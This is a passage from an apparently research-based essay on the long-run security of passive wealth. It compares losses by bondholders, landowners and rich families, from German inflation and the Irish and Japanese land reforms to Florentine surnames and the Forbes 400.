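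German savers campaigned for the state to restore some of their bonds' value. Time magazine reported a bill that would revalue $17.5 billion of war and prewar loans at 5% of the original sum, with the government accepting a moral but not a legal duty to the holders. The law passed on July 16, 1925 gave most holders less. It generally exchanged the old Reich bonds at 40 marks to 1, or 2.5%, and bonds from 1922 and 1923 at much lower rates, according to the German government's page *Old Bonds and Currencies* on Germany.info.

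People who had owned their bonds since before July 1920 got better terms. They could take part in annual draws that repaid about 12.5% of the face value, plus interest. Owners of German company bonds faced the same cutoff. According to a 1925 notice in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, they were to apply for revaluation if they had held the bonds since before July 1, 1920 and still did. Someone who had held a bond for 20 years and sold it for food in 1922 could claim nothing, so the official ratios apply only to owners who had managed to keep their bonds.

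The government had repaid most of this reduced debt by March 1945, but anyone who had made new loans to the Reich took a second loss. A 1957 law let holders of Reich securities issued between 1924 and 1945 redeem them at 10% of face value if they met certain personal conditions. Leaving interest aside, a family that recovered 125 marks from 1,000 marks of prewar bonds and put the money into new Reich bonds would have ended up with 12.50 marks.

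French savers did little better, although France was on the winning side in 1918. Many of them held rentes, government bonds with no repayment date that typically paid 3 francs a year for every 100 francs of face value. Between 1914 and 1950, French prices rose about a hundredfold, an average of 13.6% a year, so 3 francs in 1950 bought roughly what 3 centimes had bought in 1914. In 1928 the government fixed the franc at a fifth of its prewar value in gold, which made the losses up to then permanent. Most of the remaining loss came during the Second World War and just after it.

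The British equivalent of the rente was the consol, which by 1914 paid £2.50 a year per £100. British prices only tripled between 1914 and 1950, rising about 3.1% a year, so the income still bought a third of what it once had. Prices rose faster after that, and were about a hundred times their 1914 level when the Treasury redeemed the last consols in 2015. British holders had been paid on time for a century, but their income had lost about as much purchasing power as French holders' income had by 1950.

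| Holders since before 1914 | Legal claim | Share of 1914 value left |
|---|---|---|
| Germans who qualified as long-standing owners | Replaced in 1925 | At most 12.5% |
| Other Germans | Replaced in 1925 | At most 2.5% |
| French holders of rentes | Intact | About 1% in 1950 |
| British holders of consols | Intact | About 33% in 1950 |

The German figures are upper limits because the new mark bought less than a mark had in 1914. All the figures exclude the interest holders received, which is reasonable for rentiers who spent it.

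All these groups lost most of the real value of their bonds, which counts as losing the property under the test set out at the start. But only the German case fits the explanation that owners lose their property when their protector falls. The French Republic collapsed in 1940, but the franc had lost four-fifths of its gold value long before then, under a government that had won the First World War. The British state never fell. The state that protects domestic bondholders is also their debtor, so it can ruin them without falling itself if it needs the money badly enough.

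### Interest held below inflation

Lenders who expect inflation can protect themselves by demanding higher interest or moving their money elsewhere. Financial repression means policies that stop them from doing so and keep interest rates below free-market levels, often below inflation.

Reinhart and Sbrancia (2014), in *The Liquidation of Government Debt*, describe how governments capped interest rates after the Second World War and created what the two economists call a captive audience for their debt. Exchange controls kept savings in the country, other rules required pension funds and banks to hold government bonds, and bans on trading gold stopped savers from moving into gold instead. In the United States, private citizens could not hold gold coins or bullion from 1933 until the end of 1974.

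In 1951 the American Treasury also offered to exchange tradable bonds paying 2.5% for 29.5-year bonds that paid 2.75% but could not be traded. William McChesney Martin, then an assistant secretary of the Treasury, admitted to colleagues that people would think it "a trick issue", and that they would be right. Holders who accepted the exchange gave up their chance to sell when inflation rose.

Reinhart and Sbrancia studied 12 countries from 1945 to 1980, including Britain, France and the United States. In the advanced economies, interest rates were below inflation in about half of those years, compared with less than a tenth of the time since the early 1980s. In Argentina they were below inflation in every year but one.

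Reinhart and Sbrancia measured in two ways how much governments gained from low interest rates on their debt. The first measure covers only years in which interest was below inflation, which erased real debt worth an average of 0.3% to 4% of GDP a year, depending on the country. The second also includes years in which interest beat inflation but stayed below a free-market rate, and puts the government's saving at about 1% to 5% of GDP a year. In the first version of their paper (2011), they had estimated the erased debt at 3% to 4% of GDP a year for Britain and the United States and about 5% for Italy and Australia, so the exact size depends on the method.

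If a government's debt equals one year's GDP and financial repression erases 3% of GDP a year, bondholders as a group lose 3% of their holdings each year. Over ten years, they lose about a quarter of what they had.

A small gap between interest and inflation is enough to ruin a rentier, as a worked example shows. A fixed income Y has a real value after t years of

Y / (1 + π)ᵗ

where π is the yearly inflation rate. Suppose a retired couple own bonds worth 100,000 that pay 3%, and inflation is 4%. They receive 3,000 every year. After 30 years prices have risen by a factor of 1.04³⁰, or 3.24, so the 3,000 buys what 925 bought at the beginning. The principal has shrunk in the same proportion, to about 30,800 in the original money.

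Even if the couple had spent nothing and reinvested all the interest at the same rate, they would have lost about a quarter of their wealth over 30 years, since (1.03/1.04)³⁰ is about 0.75.

Reinhart and Sbrancia think that financial repression mattered more than surprise inflation for the sample as a whole, although surprise inflation played a larger part in the 1970s. Their estimates of what savers expected are rough because they had no surveys. If they are right, many bondholders could see the loss coming and had nowhere better to put their money.

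### Why the two groups fared differently

Currency explains much of the difference. Reinhart and Sbrancia list five ways governments have reduced their debts: growth, austerity, default or restructuring, a burst of inflation, and steady financial repression combined with steady inflation. The last two work only on debts in the government's own currency. A foreign government that owes pounds in London has to default openly and then negotiate with its creditors.

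Germany's debts after 1945 allow a rough comparison between its foreign and domestic creditors. Under the London Agreement of 1953, creditors wrote off about half of what Germany owed abroad. Domestic holders of Reich securities had to wait until the 1957 law and got 10%. The foreign creditors were owed foreign currency, but they also had powerful governments negotiating for them, including those that had just occupied the country, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two advantages.

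The value of backing from the creditors' own governments is hard to judge. Graf von Luckner and colleagues left colonial debts out of their comparison of first-time borrowers because the colonial power usually guaranteed them, openly or tacitly, which suggests that lenders valued such backing. But Britain and France sent troops to fight the Bolsheviks, and their bondholders still recovered almost nothing for nearly 70 years. Foreign armies have also caused losses. Spain repudiated the debts of its liberal government after a French invasion restored the absolute monarchy in 1823, and the Soviet Union never repaid the foreign debts of Latvia and Lithuania after annexing them.

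The debtor's wish to borrow again probably protected ordinary lenders more. A government that wants new loans has a reason to settle the old ones, and about half of the restructurings since 1815 postponed repayment without reducing the face value. Russia's agreement with its French creditors came within about a year of its first post-Soviet bond sale abroad. The Soviet leaders of 1918 did not plan to borrow again, and expected revolution to eliminate the capitalist lenders.

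Creditors of first-time borrowers lost a median of 54%, against 36% for creditors of other borrowers. Countries with a long record in the market may treat lenders better because they have more to lose. The gap could also arise because first-time borrowers were poorer and less stable, and it disappears once Graf von Luckner and colleagues control for income, debt and other factors.

Domestic savers had much less bargaining power as lenders. When the law obliges banks and pension funds to hold government debt, the government can borrow again however badly it has treated them. These savers also got little extra interest for the risk. People bought war bonds at 4% or 5% partly out of patriotism, and few would have seen their own government as a dangerous borrower, the way foreign lenders saw Brazil or Greece.

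Domestic savers did have political weight, which in Germany helped them get 2.5% or 12.5% back even though the state admitted no legal duty to pay anything. Financial History (2022) describes "millions of losers" from the inflation, and a fragile democracy could not ignore so many angry voters. But bondholders everywhere had to compete with taxpayers, who would have had to provide the money. Financial repression puts bondholders at an even greater disadvantage, because a yearly loss of 1% or 2% is hard to notice and nobody has to vote for it.

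The comparison is still unfair to domestic bonds in one respect, the period covered. The foreign returns span two centuries, including the long peace before 1914, while the German, French and British cases start just before the worst 36 years for European savers. A British family that bought consols in 1815 and sold them in 1900 did well, since consumer prices fell over the period. In the next century, Britain was a poor debtor on the same kind of bond.

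### Bonds missing from the record

Meyer and colleagues avoid the simplest form of survivorship bias because they include bonds in default and follow them through the losses. But their sample is still selective, because it contains only governments that managed to sell bonds in London or New York. Rulers whom bankers there turned down borrowed elsewhere, often on worse terms, and some of those loans have left no price history.

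A rough calculation shows how much the missing loans could matter. At a real return of 6% a year, 100 invested in the recorded bonds grows to 321 after 20 years. If investors also put 25 into unrecorded loans and lost all of it, they would have 321 from an investment of 125, a real return of 4.8% a year. The unrecorded losses would have to be more than twice the recorded lending to wipe out the whole gain. That seems very unlikely, so the average return was probably positive even if the exact figure is too high.

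Apart from outright repudiations, the study of haircuts includes only defaults that ended in a completed deal, so it leaves out countries still in default. Allowing for other factors, five more years in default went with a loss about 12.5 points larger. The unresolved cases are therefore likely to be worse than average, and leaving them out makes foreign lenders' losses look somewhat smaller than they were.

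The choice of London and New York creates a more serious bias, because both cities belonged to countries that won the world wars and kept their markets largely open to foreign bonds. In 1914 investors also bought foreign bonds in Paris, Berlin and Vienna. German investors lost most of their foreign assets during the First World War and in the peace settlement, including bonds whose issuers never missed a payment. A London price series shows the good returns that other holders earned on those bonds but omits the German investors' losses.

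The domestic cases are selective too, in the opposite direction. Germany, France and Britain fought in both world wars and paid for them partly at their savers' expense. Switzerland and Sweden stayed neutral, and their bondholders kept much more of their money than German or French bondholders did. A fair estimate of how often domestic bondholders lose most of their wealth would have to cover every country that had such bonds in 1914, including neutral ones, over the same number of years.

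## Great landowners in Britain, Ireland and Japan

Inflation cannot wipe out the value of land as it can that of a bond. A state can take land from its owner only by taxing it, capping the rent or transferring the title, and all of these leave records. For Britain and Ireland there is also a list of owners from before most of the losses, so historians can count the families that lost their estates as well as those that still live on them.

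### English estates since 1873

In the 1870s the British government published the *Return of Owners of Land*, the only national inventory of landowners since the Domesday survey of 1086, according to Robinson's *Landed* (1983). John Bateman used it to compile *The Great Landowners of Great Britain and Ireland*, whose last edition appeared in 1883. He mainly listed people with at least 3,000 acres that brought in £3,000 a year. The list leaves out families ruined before the 1870s, but Bateman could not have known which of the rest would last.

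Between 1977 and 1979, Heather Clemenson traced a sample of 500 great English landowners from Bateman's list. Pierce (2004) reports in *Survey* that half still owned their original estates and mansions. Pierce repeated Clemenson's survey about 25 years later and found that the same families still held more than 40% of the original estates.

Half the estates survived for about 105 years, which implies a constant annual loss rate of 0.66%, and 40% survived for about 130 years, which implies 0.70%. So English landowners have kept their estates much better than their reputation for ruin suggests, but an estate held in 1873 still had only an even chance of staying in the family until the 1970s.

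Larger estates seem to have lasted better than smaller ones. The number of great landowners halved between 1873 and 1980, but the area they held fell by only a third. From the sample, Pierce estimates that 700 aristocratic landowners still hold a tenth of England, more than the Forestry Commission, the Ministry of Defence, the National Trust and the Crown Estate hold there combined.

The surviving owners mainly credited their own training in estate management and their willingness to modernize. They may be right, but their answers are subject to survivorship bias because nobody asked the families that had sold their estates, some of which probably had well-trained heirs too. If good management did save the estates, the survivors are also weaker evidence that passive ownership is secure, since a family member was working to run each estate. Pierce found that families increasingly gave this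 work to their most able and interested member, who did not always hold the title.

Most of the families that lost their estates sold them, either because farm rents had fallen, because they had large mortgages or death duties to pay, or because no heir wanted the place. None of the surveys breaks down the losses by cause. Strict inheritance by the eldest son keeps an estate whole but leaves the family vulnerable when there is no son, and Pierce suggests that this rule may yet ruin the owners.

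Death duties are usually blamed for the breakup of Britain's great estates. The top rate rose from 8% in 1894 to 40% in 1919 and 80% after the Second World War. A family that paid 40% once every 30 years would lose the equivalent of 1.7% of its wealth each year, and after three deaths it would have 22% left. At 80%, it would have less than 1% left. Many estates could hardly have survived if their owners had paid these rates in full out of capital. But farmland qualified for relief from 1925, and families could also give an estate away before death or put it in a trust.

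The number of demolished country houses is a misleading measure of how many families lost their land, because a family could pull down a house it couldn't afford to heat and keep the farms around it. History Today's *England's Lost Houses* puts the number of houses lost in the twentieth century at 1,200 or more, perhaps one in six.

### What British peers left when they died

Someone who sells an estate at the market price loses the land but keeps its value, so the surveys can't show how much wealth the owners lost. In *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), Matthew Bond and Julien Morton instead collected all the available probate records of hereditary peers, which give the value of what each left at death.

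Research found that peers' average wealth did not fall during the agricultural depression of the late nineteenth century, when historians had usually thought the decline began. The serious decline began with the Second World War. In today's money, the average fell from over £20 million early in the twentieth century to about £5 million, according to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*. Since the 1980s it has returned to Victorian levels, adjusted for inflation, though not relative to national wealth.

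A fall of three-quarters would count as losing the property under the test set out at the start, but these figures exaggerate the fall in some ways and understate it in others. The records exclude land tied up in family settlements, which was often the main part of the fortune, and gifts made before death, which high death duties encouraged. But some peers left no English probate record, and some of them probably died with very little.

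The peerage is also not a cohort, because monarchs kept creating new peers. If 100 old peers with £10 million each lose half their money while 25 businessmen with £40 million each receive titles, the average peer's wealth rises from £10 million to £12 million. Bond and Morton found that rich new peers similarly hid the decline of the older landed ones between the wars. The newcomers' families later lost their lead, so business fortunes proved no safer than land.

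F. M. L. Thompson, a leading historian of English landed society, estimated in 1963 that about a quarter of England changed hands in the few years after the First World War, a figure that later historians have disputed. By 1989 he was stressing the landed aristocracy's survival, telling the Royal Historical Society that it "has performed an astonishing vanishing trick" and that most people wrongly believed it had been wiped out. Survivors can be less visible than losses, as in twentieth-century England, where sales and demolitions attracted more attention than the families who quietly kept their land.

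English landowners lost much of their political protection before the heaviest death duties came. The secret ballot of 1872 stopped them from checking how their tenants voted, farm workers gained the vote in 1884, and the House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911. Clemenson also dates the loss of political power to the late nineteenth century, according to *The Country House* in the London Review of Books. But the law still protected landowners' property. Courts enforced their titles, police removed trespassers, and owners who wanted to sell could take the best offer.

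### How the state bought out Ireland's landlords

Bateman's list also covers Ireland, where the landlords' fate was very different. In the 1870s about 97% of Irish farmers were tenants, and by the end of the 1920s nearly all of them owned their farms. Some families had land in both Ireland and England. The Marquesses of Lansdowne, for example, had far more land in Kerry than in England. They still own Bowood in Wiltshire, but the farms in Kerry passed to their occupiers.

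Irish landlords began to lose control in the 1870s. The secret ballot weakened their hold on elections, and in 1879 bad harvests and falling prices set off the Land War, a campaign of rent strikes and boycotts. A law of 1881 let tenants ask a land court to fix a "fair" rent for 15 years. The court cut rents by about a fifth on average, and by roughly another fifth when the first 15-year terms ended. After many small tenants gained the vote, supporters of Irish self-government won 85 of Ireland's 103 seats in the late 1885 election.

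In the same year, the government started lending tenants the full price of their farms. Earlier laws had required a deposit, which few of them could afford. The main Land Acts worked as follows:

| Year of act | How the state paid the landlord | What the tenant repaid |
|---|---|---|
| 1885 | Cash | 4% of the price a year for 49 years |
| 1891 | Government-backed land stock | 4% a year for 49 years |
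| 1903 | Cash, plus a 12% bonus | 3.25% a year for 68.5 years |
| 1909 | Mostly stock paying 3% | 3.5% a year for about 66 years |

The 1903 act, named after the Irish chief secretary George Wyndham, led to the most sales. For a farm with a rent of £100 that the courts had already cut twice, a sale worked like this:

1. The landlord and the tenants agreed on a price. The law made approval easy if the tenant's new yearly payment was 10% to 30% below the rent. Suppose it was 20% below, or £80.
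2. Since £80 was 3.25% of the price, the price was 80 / 0.0325, or £2,462.
3. The state borrowed this sum by selling stock at 2.75% interest and paid the landlord in cash.
4. The Treasury added the bonus of 12%, or £295, which brought the landlord's total to £2,757.
5. The tenant became the owner and paid the state £80 a year. Interest took 2.75% of the price and the remaining 0.5% gradually paid off the loan.

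The tenant paid less than before and the landlord received more than 27 years' rent. Both could gain because the British state borrowed much more cheaply than an Irish farmer could, and because taxpayers covered the bonus.

The compensation ratio depends on how one measures the value before the taking. If bad debts and collection costs used up a tenth of the rent, the landlord had netted £90 a year. The £2,757 brought in about £96 a year if invested at 3.5%, a ratio of 1.07, or £76 in government bonds at 2.75%, a ratio of 0.84.

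But the courts had cut the rent by a fifth twice before the state bought the land, so the £100 rent had once been about £156, or £141 after costs. An income of £96 is 0.69 of that. This ratio overstates the loss caused by the Land Acts, since farm prices fell everywhere and English rents dropped by about a quarter without any court intervening. If Irish rents would have fallen as far on their own, the ratio is about 0.9.

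Irish landlords therefore kept most of the value of their land, at least nominally. Many had to repay large mortgages out of the purchase money, and those who had put the rest into consols by 1914 would have lost about two-thirds of its real value by 1950.

Irish landlords only partly fit the claim that owners who lose their protectors lose their property. They did lose their land, and nearly all the sales came after they had lost the support of Irish voters. But they still had support in the British Parliament, where the Conservatives, traditionally their allies, passed the land purchase acts of 1885, 1891 and 1903. Sales were mostly voluntary until 1909, when a Liberal government introduced compulsory purchase in the poorest districts of the west.

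The landlords who had not sold by 1922 lost this protector too, when most of Ireland became independent. In 1923 the new Irish government made the sale of the remaining tenanted land compulsory. Landlords generally received lower prices than earlier sellers had, and were paid in bonds. Prices were lower partly because interest rates had risen, so each pound of capital earned more. Even allowing for this, these landlords did worse than those who had sold before independence.

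### Japan's absentee landlords and the frozen price

Before the Second World War, tenants farmed nearly half of Japan's cultivated land. By 1950 the figure was about 10%, according to Ouchi's *The Japanese Land Reform*. Under a law of October 1946, the state bought the land from its owners and resold it to the tenants.

Japan's land reform law treated passive owners more harshly than active ones. Absentee landlords, who lived outside the village or town where their land lay, had to sell all the land they rented out. Resident landlords could keep one hectare of it, or three in Hokkaido. Some landlords who farmed part of their own land also took fields back from tenants around the time of the reform, legally or illegally.

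The official price was supposed to reflect what a field earned. A later judgment of the Supreme Court of Japan sets out the calculation for an average rice field of about a tenth of a hectare. The field yielded 300 kg of rice a year, and its harvest and by-products were worth 248.75 yen at the prices of late 1945. After subtracting farming costs of 212.37 yen and a profit of 8.50 yen for the farmer, officials treated the remaining 27.88 yen as the income from the land itself. They then asked how much money would earn the same amount in government bonds paying 3.68%:

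27.88 / 0.0368 = 757.60 yen

This was slightly more than the 727 yen that such fields sold for in 1943, according to a bank survey. Landlords also received a supplement of about 220 yen, which brought the total close to the land's value based on the rent they collected.

The government then left the price unchanged while the yen collapsed. The table combines the court's price with the official rice prices that Ouchi gives.

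| Year | Official price of 150 kg of rice | Rice the land price would buy | Share of its 1945 value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 150 yen | 758 kg | 100% |
| 1949 | 4,600 yen | 25 kg | 3.3% |
| 1950 | Over 6,200 yen | About 18 kg | 2.4% |

Measured in rice, the compensation ratio was about 0.03 for a landlord who received the money in 1949. Those who received it earlier and spent it quickly got more. Ouchi estimates that by 1950 the price of a field was worth about 5% of one year's harvest. The state had offered tenants 24 years to pay, but they hardly needed it. Some landlords had forests, which the reform exempted, or investments outside farming. Many had enough education to find office work, but a few ended up destitute.

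Even the 1945 price may have been low, because officials based it on rice prices that the government controlled. The supplement, which did depend on rent, valued the landlord's share of the crop at 55 yen per 150 kg, while farmers who sold rice to the state received 150 yen. The 150 yen was partly an incentive to grow more rice, so it wasn't a pure market price. But a landlord whose rent was 39% of the harvest received little more than a third of what farmers were paid for the same amount of rice.

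Landlords sued, arguing that the frozen price was not the "just compensation" that the new constitution promised. One had received the purchase order for a dry field in November 1947, after the price of rice had risen several times. The Supreme Court ruled against this landlord in December 1953. The majority held that just compensation meant a reasonable sum, not necessarily a market price. It saw no need to raise the price of land along with the price of rice, because rice prices had risen to cover farmers' costs and landlords had no direct part in production.

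Four judges dissented, at least in part. Mano argued that if the nation wanted the land, taxpayers should pay its full value instead of leaving the cost to the landlords. Saito pointed out that a later regulation had raised the official multiple for land prices sevenfold, which made the old figure hard to defend. The price of rice had risen far more, to over 40 times its late-1945 level by 1950.

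Japan seems at first to be the clearest case of landowners losing their protector and then their land. The empire surrendered in August 1945, the occupation authorities demanded land reform that December, and the purchase law followed in 1946. Two of the dissenting judges, Inoue and Iwamatsu, said the landlords had submitted because they could not resist the occupiers. *Land Reform in Japan* (Williamson 1951), written by an occupation official, presents land reform as an answer to Asia's political and military upheavals.

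The majority of the judges traced the landlords' losses to before Japan's defeat. The wartime government had frozen rents at their September 1939 level and controlled land prices from 1941, so landlords' property was losing value while Japan was still winning battles. The judges thought Japan might eventually have carried out such a reform on its own, though more slowly. The defeat probably explains the speed and scale of the taking, but the government had already begun to favor tenants, who grew the rice it needed for the war.

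### Land reforms since 1900

England, Ireland and Japan are famous cases and don't show what usually happened to landlords. Several researchers have tried to count land reforms around the world, but their results depend heavily on what they include.

| Count | Countries and period | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albertus | Outside Latin America, since 1900 | Redistribution of land | 54 episodes in 45 countries |
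| Bhattacharya and colleagues | 165 countries, 1900–2010 | Major land laws with any of 12 aims | 372 laws |
| Bagnall | 101 postcolonial countries, 1945–2020 | Market-oriented and state-oriented reforms | 123 reforms, 37 of them state-oriented |

The political scientist Michael Albertus made the count most relevant to landlords. In *Latin America in Comparative Perspective* (2015), he reports that more than a third of all countries, counting those in Latin America, redistributed land in the last century. *On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (Davies, Mehlum and colleagues, 2022) cites his estimate that Latin American governments alone expropriated and redistributed 128 million hectares between 1930 and 2008. That is about ten times the area of England.

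The 372 land reform laws collected by Bhattacharya, Mitra and Ulubasoglu (2019) in *The political economy of land reform enactments* were not all expropriations. Bhattacharya (2020), in *Land and Macroeconomics*, explains that their 12 aims include giving away empty public land, joining up scattered fields and returning collective farms to the owners from whom an earlier government took them. Bagnall (2025), in *Land Reform and Political Change in the Postcolonial World*, classes 86 of 123 reforms as market-oriented, meaning that they relied on property rights and voluntary sales. By that definition, the Irish purchases before 1909 would mostly be market-oriented, and the Japanese reform would be state-oriented.

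Bhattacharya also groups together the laws that threaten landlords most: limits on how much land one person may own, expropriation, and redistribution. The variable for this group changes from 0 to 1 when a country first passes such a law and then stays at 1. Its average of 0.196 across all countries and years therefore means that about 20% of the country-years came after a first reform, not that landlords faced a 20% chance of a taking each year. If the typical reform came halfway through the period, about 39% of countries had one, which is close to Albertus's "more than one-third". But Bhattacharya's expropriation category excludes land that governments confiscated for collective farming, so it misses some of the most complete losses.

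Landlords look much less secure worldwide than in England alone. English owners never faced a national program of redistribution, yet about half of the great estates had left their families by the late 1970s. In more than a third of countries, owners also faced the risk that the state would take their land. That share probably understates the risk where large landlords were common, because countries with few of them had little to redistribute. However, many reforms exempted part of each estate, and states did not always take much land under the laws they passed.

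Albertus's worldwide count of land redistributions also gives the best evidence about landlords' protectors. More than 80% of the redistributions outside Latin America happened when the ruling group had split from the landed elite and few institutions could restrain it. Most of the others were minor. The count includes only cases where land changed hands, so that percentage alone can't show that such splits raise the risk. Albertus therefore also compared years with and without redistribution across countries, and found redistribution more frequent under the same two conditions. A split deprives landlords of their protector, but a government that already plans to take their land may cause the split.

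Irish landlords had lost control of most Irish parliamentary seats, but Parliament and the courts still limited what a government could do to those who sold before 1922. Japanese landlords faced an occupying army with no reason to favor them and a parliament that had to satisfy that army. Compensation was roughly 70 to 110 percent of the land's value in Ireland and about 3 percent in Japan by 1949. This fits Albertus's pattern, though two countries are far too few to confirm it.

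Albertus found that dictatorships redistributed land more often than democracies did. Davies and colleagues offer one explanation, a model in which an autocrat confiscates land to head off democracy and gives some of it to members of the elite in return for their loyalty. Bhattacharya and colleagues, however, link transitions to democracy with more land reforms aimed at the poor. The two findings are compatible because a country in transition differs from a settled democracy, and because many of the reforms in the larger dataset took nothing from landlords.

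People who gain land through redistribution can also lose it if the state redistributes again. In a newer global study, *Redistributive Land Reforms, Agricultural Productivity, and Structural Change*, Mitra, Shifa and colleagues (2026) found that redistributive reforms lowered farm output per hectare, and lowered it more when countries redistributed repeatedly. They suggest that insecure ownership may be part of the reason.

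None of these datasets follows individual owners, so they can't show what share of families kept their estates, as Clemenson's sample does for England. They also concentrate on reforms, which leaves out many people who lost land to settlers. Albertus's book *Land Power* (2025) includes these losses in a "Great Reshuffle" of land over the past two centuries. In a talk on the book, summarized in Stanford CDDRL's *How Land Shapes the Fate of Societies* (2025), Albertus gave the example of the Agua Caliente reservation in Palm Springs, California, which federal policy divided into a checkerboard of Indigenous and non-Indigenous ownership. A count of expropriated landlords would leave out the Agua Caliente, just as Bateman's list leaves out everyone who lost their land before 1873.

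## Rich families traced across generations

Land records show who held an estate but little about how a family fared after losing it. Some families stayed well off after a state took most of what they owned, while others spent fortunes that nobody had tried to take. An old family's present wealth or poverty is therefore poor evidence of whether its title was secure or its property was seized.

### Florentine surnames in 1427 and 2011

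In 1427 the Florentine Republic, short of money after its wars with Milan, had officials record what every household owned. Their survey covered about 10,000 families with 1,900 surnames. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, compared it with the city's tax records for 2011. Nobody can draw that many family trees across six centuries, so the two economists treated people with the same surname as probable relatives:

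1. They estimated the typical wealth of each surname in 1427, allowing for age and sex.
2. They assigned that figure to the people in Florence who had the surname in 2011.
3. They measured how much present-day wealth rises with ancestral wealth.

The last step gives an elasticity, β. If one family's ancestors were r times as rich as another's, its descendants are on average r^β times as rich. The estimated β is between 0.02 and 0.03 for wealth and about 0.04 for earnings. Descendants of a family at the 90th percentile in 1427 have about 12% more real estate wealth today than descendants of one at the 10th percentile, and earn about 5% more.

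Economists would have expected no gap, because the elasticity of earnings between parents and children in Italy today is about 0.5, and 0.5 multiplied by itself 19 times is practically zero.

But a 12% gap is weak evidence that fortunes last. With β at 0.025, one family's ancestors had to be about a hundred times as rich as another's to produce that gap, since 100^0.025 is 1.12. If the richer family had kept its whole advantage, it would still be a hundred times as rich. The tax records also don't show whether anyone still owns a house or farm that their ancestors held in 1427.

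Part of the gap comes from poor families staying poor. More than two-fifths of the descendants of the least wealthy third were still in the bottom third in 2011. Freschi (2024) found that the descendants of foundlings, who had no family estate to lose, still had lower incomes in 2005 than a comparison group.

A shared surname is an unreliable sign of descent, and false matches push β toward zero. The estimate rose slightly when Barone and Mocetti gave more weight to rare or typically Florentine surnames. They also shuffled the modern surnames at random a million times, and fewer than 1% of the shuffles gave a link as strong as the real one.

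The Florentine data have their own survivorship problem, because more than half of the surnames recorded in 1427 are missing from the 2011 sample. Some families died out, had no sons or moved away. Others are still in Florence, but privacy rules hid any surname with five or fewer taxpayers, which accounts for about 400 of the roughly 1,100 missing names. The surnames that remained had earned more on average in 1427 than the missing ones, but their average wealth was not significantly different.

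Barone and Mocetti addressed this by adding the missing families back with random present-day earnings and wealth, as if ancestral wealth had made no difference to their descendants. β then falls to 0.016 for earnings and 0.010 for wealth, so people whose ancestors were a hundred times as rich would be only about 5% richer today. For β to fall to zero, the descendants of the rich among the missing families would have to be poorer than the descendants of the poor. Barone and Mocetti consider that implausible without a revolution that overturned the whole social order, which Florence did not have.

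### Families whose property was taken

White Southerners who held other people as slaves lost their legal claim to them when the Confederacy, which protected that claim, lost the American Civil War. The Fourteenth Amendment then ruled out compensation. Abolition righted a great wrong, but it is still a clear case of owners losing their protector and then an entire class of property.

*The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) compares Southern households that had been equally wealthy in 1860 but held different numbers of slaves. Those with more slaves had lost substantially more of their wealth by 1870. Their sons had almost caught up with the sons of the comparison households by 1900, and their grandsons had fully caught up by 1940.

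One reason, according to the working paper by Ager and colleagues, is that the sons married into other former slaveholding families. An earlier draft, *The intergenerational effects of a large wealth shock*, adds that sons moved into white-collar jobs and that their connections probably helped them find work and credit. Business talent and skills seem to have mattered less.

"Caught up" here means drawing level with other white Southern families who had been as rich before the war, not regaining the fortune of 1860. The former slaveholders had also kept much of their land, and by 1877 their political allies again controlled the Southern states and could protect their property.

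The Chinese elite lost more. The Communist government redistributed land in the 1950s, and the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976 was partly an attack on educated families. *Cultural Persistence through Revolutions* (Yang, Alesina and colleagues) describes both campaigns as attempts to stop families from passing on advantages through inheritance and schooling. Yet *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) finds that people whose grandparents belonged to the old elite now earn 16% more than people from other households and have about 11% more years of schooling. It also finds that families passed down skills and values, and that kinship networks survived.

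The grandchildren's 16% income advantage is far smaller than a landlord's fortune, and it did not come from the old estates. If a landlord's family and a charitable trust lost identical farms in the same reform, the family's children could still study hard, marry well and ask an uncle for a job, but the trust would have no means of recovering. In the argument from old fortunes, human owners resemble the trust because they can no longer sell their skills and live only on what they own.

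Both cases count as losses in a test of the claim about protectors, but a survey of who is well off today would count many of the same families as survivors.

### Who drops off the Forbes 400

The disappearance of a fortune does not show that it was seized. Most of the names on the first *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans, published in 1982, have since dropped off, although the United States has had no revolution, no lost war at home and no general confiscation in that time.

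Arnott, Bernstein and Wu (2015), in *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth*, followed the first list to 2014. They wanted to rebut Thomas Piketty's forecast that inherited fortunes would keep growing, but their count includes the families that dropped out. Later researchers have made similar counts:

| Count | Period | Who was still listed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Arnott and colleagues, individuals | 1982–2014 | 34 of about 400 |
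| Arnott and colleagues, families | 1982–2014 | 69 of 297 (23%) |
| Gomez, households | 1983–2017 | Under 10% |
| Zheng, families | 1982–2018 | 20% |

The individual and household counts are low partly because people die. The original members were 62 years old on average, so Gomez, an economist at Columbia University, was unlikely to find many of the same households 34 years later. The family counts are less affected by deaths because they include heirs. A fall to 23% in 32 years means about 4.5% of the remaining families left each year, and the figure from Zheng (2021) implies almost the same rate.

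Zheng also reports that about 10% of the list's members drop off each year. If everyone had faced that risk, only about 2% of the original families would have remained by 2018. Many of those who drop off are near the bottom of the list and may return later, or are replaced by their heirs.

Families dropped off the Forbes 400 at a rate of 4.5% a year, more than six times the rate at which great English families lost their estates after 1873. But a family could drop off the list without losing any money, because new fortunes raised the cutoff from $75 million in 1982 to about $1.5 billion in 2014, an eightfold increase after inflation. A family at the 1982 cutoff whose real wealth grew sevenfold would no longer have made the list in 2014.

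Arnott and colleagues estimate that the original families' fortunes grew about sixfold on average, more than doubling in real terms. The estimate doesn't cover a family's fortune after the family leaves the list, so it would miss a later collapse. Even so, most of the turnover on the list looks like dilution.

Among people who had been in the top 30, founders lost ground to the rest of the list by 1.1% a year, their children by 3.2% and their grandchildren by 6%. Heirs are closer than founders to being passive owners, since most founders were still running the companies that had made them rich. But heirs also have to share the fortune, so a list of individuals misses wealth spread across many relatives. By 2014, David Rockefeller, with about $3 billion, was the only person from the ten richest families of 1918 still listed. Arnott and colleagues treat his $3 billion as the whole family's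 wealth when they calculate that it fell by 97% relative to the average American's income, although there were hundreds of Rockefellers by then.

Turnover has also slowed. Fernholz and Hagler (2024), in *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400*, linked relatives on the lists from 1985 to 2020, so that Steve Jobs and his widow, for example, count as one family. The correlation between a family's rank in one year and its rank five years later rose from about 0.55 in the late 1980s to over 0.7 after 2010, and far fewer new families entered the top 100. Fernholz and Hagler suggest this may be because the richest earned higher returns, more members died in the early years, or the list became more reliable.

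### The missing billionaires

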